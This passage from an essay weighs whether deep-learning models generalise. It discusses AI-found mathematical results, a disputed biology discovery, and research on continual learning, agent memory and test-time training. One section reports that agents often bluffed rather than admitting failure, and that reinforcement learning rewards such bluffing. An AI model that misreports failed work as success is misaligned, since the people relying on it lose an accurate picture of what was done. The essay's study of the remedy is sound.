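because someone without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Twenty bits means about a million possibilities, and forty means about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use number systems of increasing size with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that this list is fairly short, and that a related proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a longer one.

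OpenAI (2026) says it gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems, without any added software for searching through proof strategies. People checked and simplified the proof afterwards, but the model came up with the idea. Its notes show that it tried a wide range of approaches, mostly looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same nine people would have found the counterexample in a similar time if someone had brought them together to look for it. She also warns that the published result leaves out all the times AI wrongly claimed to have a proof.

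*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a many-agent system, built on a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that found the same central approach without internet access after 15 rounds of exploration. The system carried partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. However, the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they knew it was worth the effort.

### Three points with one destination

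The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant indicates whether such a map keeps nearby points apart. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map over the complex numbers keeps nearby points apart everywhere, it also never sends two distant points to the same place.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It sends $(x,y,z)$ to the point with coordinates

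$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z .
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. One can check this by hand. For the second point, $1+xy$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the first coordinate is $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$, and the other two are zero. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verified the map with a proof-checking program.

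Finding the counterexample was much harder than checking it. With polynomials of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, and the three formulas have only 360 coefficients to adjust. The mathematician Terence Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026).

Tao also gives a geometric explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split in three ways into a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, so multiplication sends three pairs to the same product. If the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, a small change to a pair can't turn one split into another. The explanation also needs a slice of the space of such pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation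 that one exists, but has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

In hindsight, the counterexample was close to classical algebra, but the formula doesn't show how Fable found it or how many candidates it rejected. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge, so people chose the target. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that mathematicians get the "how" from current models without the "why".

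### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two $n$ by $n$ matrices (tables of numbers) takes about $n^3$ multiplications by the usual method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$. By 2024, researchers had lowered it to about 2.371, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's models proved in October 2026 that 9/4 is achievable, and in November that no lower exponent is possible. Doubling $n$ for large matrices multiplies the work by 8 with the usual method, about 5.2 with the 2024 method, and about 4.8 with an exponent of 9/4.

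The October proof relies on a way to multiply polynomials using few multiplications of numbers. Two polynomials with ten coefficients each can be multiplied with 19 multiplications instead of the obvious 100, by computing the product's values at 19 points and working out its coefficients from those. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain how the proof turns such products into matrix products. One step extracts three short products from a single long one, two of them from its lowest and highest coefficients, with a third squeezed in. Specialists had most of what they needed for over thirty years: the surrounding theory is Strassen's from the 1980s, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, obtained the bound by combining OpenAI's polynomial constructions with tools from 1981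 and 1990. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the argument into an explicit algorithm.

The November proof is much further from published work. Earlier lower bounds showed only that one needs some multiple of $n^2$ multiplications, such as $2.5n^2$, which still allows an exponent of 2. Maier (2026) outlines the 111-page argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers prove that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the faster method can't exist. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.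 OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Outsiders don't know how many attempts either proof took.

Two other results had come out in the few days before the lower bound. Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds the links with the lowest total weight that connect a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without randomness. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

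### Two readings of the proofs

These results refute Bouchard's premise. Many people also take them to show that models generalise well beyond their training data. Nobody had written down the answers, and in two of the three cases the training text favoured the wrong one. Most experts believed Erdős was right in one case, and many expected an exponent of 2 in the other. A system that can only stay close to its training text should have repeated these opinions.

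On another reading, mathematics suits these systems unusually well. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. After 200 independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of at least one proof, and a checking program can discard the failures. A bookkeeping agent with the same success rate would produce about four correct sets of books in 200 attempts, and someone would have to redo much of the work to find them. Developers also train models heavily on problems with checkable answers. Aaronson hopes that the upheaval will stay within "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

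OpenAI's releases show how much selection and checking matter. When one of its models solved ten major problems, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried others without success and had not spent a lot on any of them, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by Mowshowitz. In October, a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts that it had not formalised.

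Being able to make many attempts doesn't fully explain these results, though. A checker only rejects bad proofs, and no realistic number of random tries would produce the November lower bound. A model has to generalise a good deal before even one attempt in a million can succeed, let alone one in fifty. The first reading therefore seems right about how far models can get in mathematics. The second explains why they can get that far and still be unreliable in office work, where every attempt counts.

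### What Bouchard can still claim

One possible reply is to ask for a deeper kind of novelty, such as a foundational theory on the scale of the greatest ones of the last century. Hardly any human mathematician has founded such a theory, so this standard would make nearly everyone a weak generaliser. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released in October and found no theory of this kind. The proofs often used an established method in a new setting, though Xie graded some devices as new. These findings are provisional, since they come from an AI's reading of the proofs and an incomplete search of the literature.

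A better reply for Bouchard is that models may generalise widely only in fields where developers can give them enormous amounts of practice with automatic checks, and poorly elsewhere. That would fit the record of GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the ideas for the network algorithm but completed only half of CoworkerBench's simulated workdays on all three runs. But this claim is narrower than the essay's. If training affects a deep-learning system's ability to generalise this much, the system's reach doesn't always extend "just barely" beyond the data, and more kinds of practice might extend it further.

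Evidence from fields without automatic checks could decide between the readings, and biology already has a disputed case. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work. In October, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that nobody yet knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

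If Claude had learned of the Copenhagen work, the discovery would be a form of contamination. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If Claude had neither learned of the work nor received that extra guidance, the overlap counts in its favour, because the agents independently found something that specialists also considered worth pursuing. Even then, as in mathematics, the agents could make many attempts with little effort. They could compare millions of sequences in a database, but only laboratory work can establish what an enzyme does.

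The case so far gives little support to either reading. Anthropic could make it more informative by publishing the instructions, the agents' logs and the candidates they rejected. A better test would be a new search, using a model trained before any related work existed and instructions fixed in advance. The agents would name their twenty best candidates, specialists using ordinary methods would name twenty more, and a laboratory would test all forty without knowing who had chosen each one. If the agents' candidates worked about as often as the specialists', that would be good evidence of generalisation in a field where no program can check the answer. If hardly any worked, the successes in mathematics would seem to depend much more on automatic checking.

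## Whether new ideas within deep learning could remove the failures

Many people who think language models generalise poorly still work on neural networks. They expect a better design or training method to succeed where more of the current training won't. Bouchard's essay allows for this possibility, and investors have put billions of dollars into pursuing it.

The news site Transformer describes two of the largest investments in new approaches. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025, saying that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build networks that predict the consequences of actions. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, raised a similar sum for Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to build agents that learn entirely from their own experience. The company will have to overcome the enormous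 amount of practice that agents need when they start from nothing. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. These opinions are informed, but LeCun and Silver have a financial interest in theirs, and Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

A better argument is that researchers have already removed some weaknesses. The reversal curse persisted after ordinary training on trillions of tokens, but training on reversed text largely overcame it. Brains are also evidence that some networks of adjustable connections can generalise well, since a good bookkeeper learns a supplier's habits from two or three invoices. This doesn't show that deep learning can do the same, because nobody knows whether brains learn by anything like gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that developers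 use to train networks.

### Learning new things without losing old ones

The obvious way to make a deployed model learn from its work is to keep training it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the main difficulty back to 1989, when researchers found that updating a network's shared weights for new material could overwrite what it had learned before. Suppose training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to correct an error $e$ on a new case $B$. The network's output on an old case $A$ then changes by about

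$$\Delta f(A) \approx -\eta\, e\, \nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B),$$

where $\nabla f(A)$ lists how sensitive the output on $A$ is to each weight. The change is large when both cases depend heavily on the same weights.

A tiny network could decide whether an invoice is for travel by adding a weight shared by all invoices to a weight for the supplier. A total of 1 means travel and −1 means something else. If all the weights start at 0.5, a taxi firm and a courier both score 1, which is right for the taxi firm and wrong for the courier. Training on the courier's invoices alone lowers the shared weight and the courier's weight by 1 each. The courier now scores −1, which is correct, but the taxi firm scores 0, halfway between the two answers. Lowering only the courier's weight, by 2, would have made both scores correct, but nothing in the courier's invoices favours that solution. Giving each supplier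 only its own weight would prevent the damage, but the network could then learn nothing about one supplier from another.

Developers can mix old examples into the new training, which works but requires storing the old data and training on it again. They can also change fewer weights. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes sparse memory fine-tuning, which updates only the memory slots that new material activates much more strongly than ordinary text does. When Jessy Lin and colleagues tested this in 2025, learning new facts lowered a model's score on older questions by 11%, compared with 89% when they adjusted all the weights.

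*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as its own teacher. One copy is given a question and an expert's answer, and the other is given only the question. The second copy writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the first. The model therefore trains on its own answers instead of the expert's, which should disturb its other skills less. In a test of choosing the right software tool, the model got 42% right on its own and 100% when given the matching expert answer, so the first copy could teach the second. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas a model trained by ordinary imitation lost its earlier skills.

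A close relative of this method did badly over a longer sequence of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) had found that, when learning a programming task, it damaged other abilities less, relative to what it gained, than the standard method, GRPO. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on four subjects in turn. Self-distillation first raised its mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it only to 44.7%. After three more subjects, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the original model's 48.9%. The GRPO model learned less at first but finished above the original in every category.

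Wang and colleagues blame the density of the training signal: because every token is a target, training reinforces the teacher's odd wording habits as often as its good ideas, and the next version of the teacher passes those habits back. A model doing a real job might need hundreds of updates, and neither study shows that any method is safe for that many.

The model could also choose its own updates. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, summarises a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that works out which of its 27 billion weights to change. They tested it by giving it a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models performed better after the repair. Repairing a known fault is probably easier than learning a firm's procedures, because a working version existed before the fault.

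Even if these systems forgot nothing, Bouchard's complaint that they learn too slowly would still stand. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model the contents of encyclopaedia articles on recent disasters, totalling about 200,000 tokens. To do this, they generated questions and answers about five times as long as the articles, whereas a person would just read the articles once.

### Adjusting the weights for one case

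Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for each new problem. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used it on Chollet's ARC puzzles. Their program hid each of a puzzle's solved examples in turn to use as a practice question, and made more practice questions by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. It trained a small set of extra weights on these questions, attempted the puzzle, and started afresh for the next one. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way, and accuracy was up to six times as high as without test-time training.

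This addresses one of the failures that matter most to Bouchard, the failure to learn an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. A bookkeeping agent could likewise hide each of a supplier's ten past invoices in turn and practise choosing its account. But it would be hard to create more practice examples from those ten. Rotating a grid leaves the puzzle's rule intact, but changing an invoice from £40 to £4,000 may mean the purchase should be recorded as equipment instead of an expense. Someone who knows bookkeeping would have to say which changes don't affect the choice of account.

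### Practice at combining known parts

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni returned to the "jump twice" problem that their earlier networks had failed. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Each problem had its own invented language that gave the words new meanings. The network saw a few examples and then had to interpret new combinations of words. Memorising what a word meant didn't help, because the meaning would be different in the next problem.

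People who tried a similar task gave the systematic answer about 80% of the time. The network did about as well and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. It got nearly all the new "jump" commands right but failed completely on commands longer than those it had practiced on. In 2025, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to moving shapes on a grid. Their small network handled new combinations of familiar movements, such as a shift with a rotation, much better than GPT-4o or o3-mini.

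A company could try the same approach with imaginary firms, each with its own account names and posting rules, so that an agent would have to read the rules instead of relying on habit. The results so far suggest that the agent would cope with new combinations of rules like those it had practised on. They give no reason to expect it to cope with much longer jobs, where office agents often fail.

### Getting more from the same text

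Office records are scarce, so a method that learns more from each page would help. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could do with a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power. Models trained in the ordinary way eventually memorised the text. The researchers prevented this by using about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero unless the data keeps pushing it away. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. By their estimate, the best combination could match ordinary training on about five times as much text. A single network one-eighth the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

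This partly supports Gwern's speculation that large networks under strong pressure against memorising would generalise better. But a fivefold improvement would hardly close the gap between how much data models and humans need, even after allowing for what children learn by seeing, touching and asking questions. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train leading models on more than 10 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues mainly measured prediction error, though their models also did better on standard tests.

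### Predicting states instead of tokens

LeCun's design, called JEPA, changes what the network predicts. A language model has to predict every token, including details that don't matter. In JEPA, one network turns the visible part of a scene into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the hidden part. A third network predicts the second list from the first, and training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the actual one. The lists can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. Without safeguards, the networks could reduce the difference by giving every scene the same list, so designers typically make one of the first two networks change more slowly than the other.

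For office work, the hope is that a network could represent an invoice by its supplier, amount and purpose, ignore the layout, and predict what happens to the accounts if somebody posts it twice. Nobody seems to have tested that. The best results so far are in robotics. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in new surroundings could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects, and Meta reported a success rate of 65% to 80%.

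Predicting tokens may also produce some knowledge of states. Transformer cites a 2022 experiment in which a small network, trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. But another network, which predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, had an internal map with many streets that could not exist. Such a network may do well until a road closes, so the case for predicting states directly is reasonable, though the evidence on office agents does not directly bear on it.

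### Notes instead of new weights

Most companies leave the model's weights unchanged and give the agent better access to its past. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important combination is a lasting workspace with files and logs, plus reusable written procedures. The simplest method is to give the model the whole history, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that sessions have limits and that models attend less reliably to very long texts. Retrieval supplies only the past cases that seem relevant. According to *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), missing or badly matched cases can make an agent generalise worse. A critic agent, such as the one in the Remote Labor Index, can catch slips, but Mollick's critics never objected to his joyless literature course. A critic may also miss whatever the main agent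 misses if both use the same model.

Written lessons can help agents a good deal. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave agents 97 simulated banking requests four times. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents, and some could also keep notes. When the notes were based only on whether each attempt had succeeded, Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times its rate without notes. When the agent also received the correct steps after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the rate without notes. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

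The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system. Since the requests were repeated, the agents may have recalled answers instead of learning how the bank works. Recall is useful in a repetitive job, but it is not generalisation. Without notes, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the requests. With corrections, it solved 22 of those at least once. It kept failing the other 62 even though it had received the right steps after its first attempt, so missing information can't fully explain those failures.

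Notes can also get worse as an agent revises them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without any notes. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its general lessons after each. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every one. In another experiment, four agents had full control over their own notes:

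| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best score is expected, because the researchers picked the highest point afterwards and it was probably partly luck. But luck is unlikely to explain falls of 22 points. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 did better with its notes than without them.

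Zhang and colleagues found that the agents grouped unlike cases together and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. A bookkeeping agent might record that one invoice from the florist was for van repairs, and later shorten the note to "florist: vehicle costs". Keeping the raw records worked about as well as most summaries, but an agent can't reread years of them before every task.

Written lessons can interfere with each other, much like the interference that damages weights. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent kept all its lessons together, those from one kind of programming task hurt its performance on others. Keeping separate notes for each kind raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 in a 12-round test. In a larger set of trials, separate notes beat shared notes by 0.063 and no updates by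 0.055, so shared notes did slightly worse than no updates. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) explains that deleting a bad lesson doesn't correct the work an agent did under its influence, or the newer lessons it drew from that work.

### Whether agents improve at a job

No test from 2026 properly measures whether an agent gets better at a stable job over several weeks, which an employer would want to know. Several come closer than tests in which the agent always starts with no experience of the job. In *SimSkill* (2026), an agent practised traffic simulation for about 80 hours over five days and stored 150 procedures, which helped some models but not others. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), teams of agents with one memory design kept their gains over long sequences of tasks, while teams with other designs were more likely to lose them.

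*Use and Disuse* (2026) tested agents on 300 consecutive tasks, giving them the right answer after each. On medical diagnosis, the best agent's average score over all tasks so far was still rising at the end. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agent was still learning, because a running average can keep rising long after learning stops. An agent that gets 50% of its first 100 cases right and 70% of the rest averages 60% after 200 cases and 63% after 300, although it learned nothing after the first 100.

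*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is closest to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's computer chip. It then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, patch the design, prepare a security review and write notices for customers. Each assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them before it can start the next. The weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes throughout all 120 jobs.

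With feedback and a second try at each assignment, Claude Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 28 jobs. The 47.7% counts assignments it never reached as failures. The published pass rates imply that it reached 378 of the 600 assignments and passed 286 of those 378, or 76%. So it usually passed the assignments it reached, but seldom passed five in a row.

The test doesn't show whether experience helped. Later assignments have more requirements, and an agent only reaches them in jobs that suit it, so pass rates at different stages aren't comparable. The feedback and second try raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but this gain could come from correcting the current work. To measure the value of experience, someone would have to run the same agent with its notes erased before each job. *Continual Learning Exam* recommends this comparison but doesn't include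 it.

### Training a model to admit failure

An agent that can't do a task causes much less trouble if it says so, but the agents in Zapier's tests usually didn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages bluffing because it sometimes rewards a guess but never rewards an agent for admitting it can't do the task.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, add a third outcome. A correct result earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback, such as "I don't know", earns an amount $c$ in between. If $c$ is 0.8, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 80%. In practice, models trained with this reward alone sometimes learned to give up every time. Once all the answers in a group are refusals, the model has nothing to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise

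$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the chance of success and $p_E$ the chance of error. The first term falls steeply as success becomes rare, so there is always pressure to go on solving problems.

On competition mathematics, the most cautious setting cut a small model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the ordinary model always gave an answer, it was right about 21% of the time. The cautious model was right about 18% of the time, wrong about 9% of the time, and declined to answer the rest. When it did answer, it was right about two times in three, compared with about one in five for the ordinary model.

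Training an agent to flag its failures could be worth more to an employer than a modest rise in skill, because staff would know which jobs to take back. In mathematics, this training made failures visible but no less common. In Minesweeper, where one bad move can end the game, it also raised the success rate. The training needs a reliable check that tells errors from successes, and much office work has no such check. The agent must also recognise its limits on new kinds of task, since one that has learned to identify hard equations may not notice that it has misunderstood a lease.

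### When a change still counts as deep learning

Whether these remedies are the kind that Bouchard's essay leaves room for depends on what counts as deep learning. A reasonable definition is training a network with many layers by using gradient descent to adjust its weights and reduce a measure of error. By that definition, self-distillation, test-time training, stronger weight decay and JEPA are all deep learning. They also change how a network learns from its data, so they would count as new ideas under a definition chosen beforehand.

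It is less clear whether they are fundamental. Researchers have used weight decay since the 1980s, and making it 30 times as strong adjusts a known method. If a change that small removed most of the weakness, it would be fairer to attribute the weakness to the usual training methods than to deep learning itself.

Meta-learning is harder to classify. Lake and Baroni used a standard kind of network and changed only its practice problems. Bouchard could therefore call the result mere training, although the network learned to interpret languages it had never practised, which is generalisation by any ordinary definition. Written notes may remove a failure without changing the network, so they can help the employer but do not settle whether deep learning itself could remove the failure.

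Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs are a borderline case of deep learning. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net that still has holes no matter how densely it is woven, and wants to add explicit concepts that the system can rearrange. The company reports that its system suggested a butterfly-wing structure for a sheet that had to be strong, light and flexible. When two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic part was needed.

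DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, is a stronger example. A symbolic program worked out the consequences of a diagram, and a language model suggested extra points and lines whenever the program got stuck. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. The symbolic program solved 14 without the language model, and GPT-4 solved none. At the time, a critic of deep learning could fairly say that the rules written by people were essential. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the geometry problem, by reasoning in ordinary language without a symbolic program.

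An agent that writes its own Python is harder to classify. The interpreter that runs the program is symbolic, as Marcus points out, but the network still has to work out what program to write, just as a person with a calculator has to know what to calculate. When GPT-5.4 wrote Python programs to produce Brainfuck code, the network came up with the method and the interpreter carried it out exactly.
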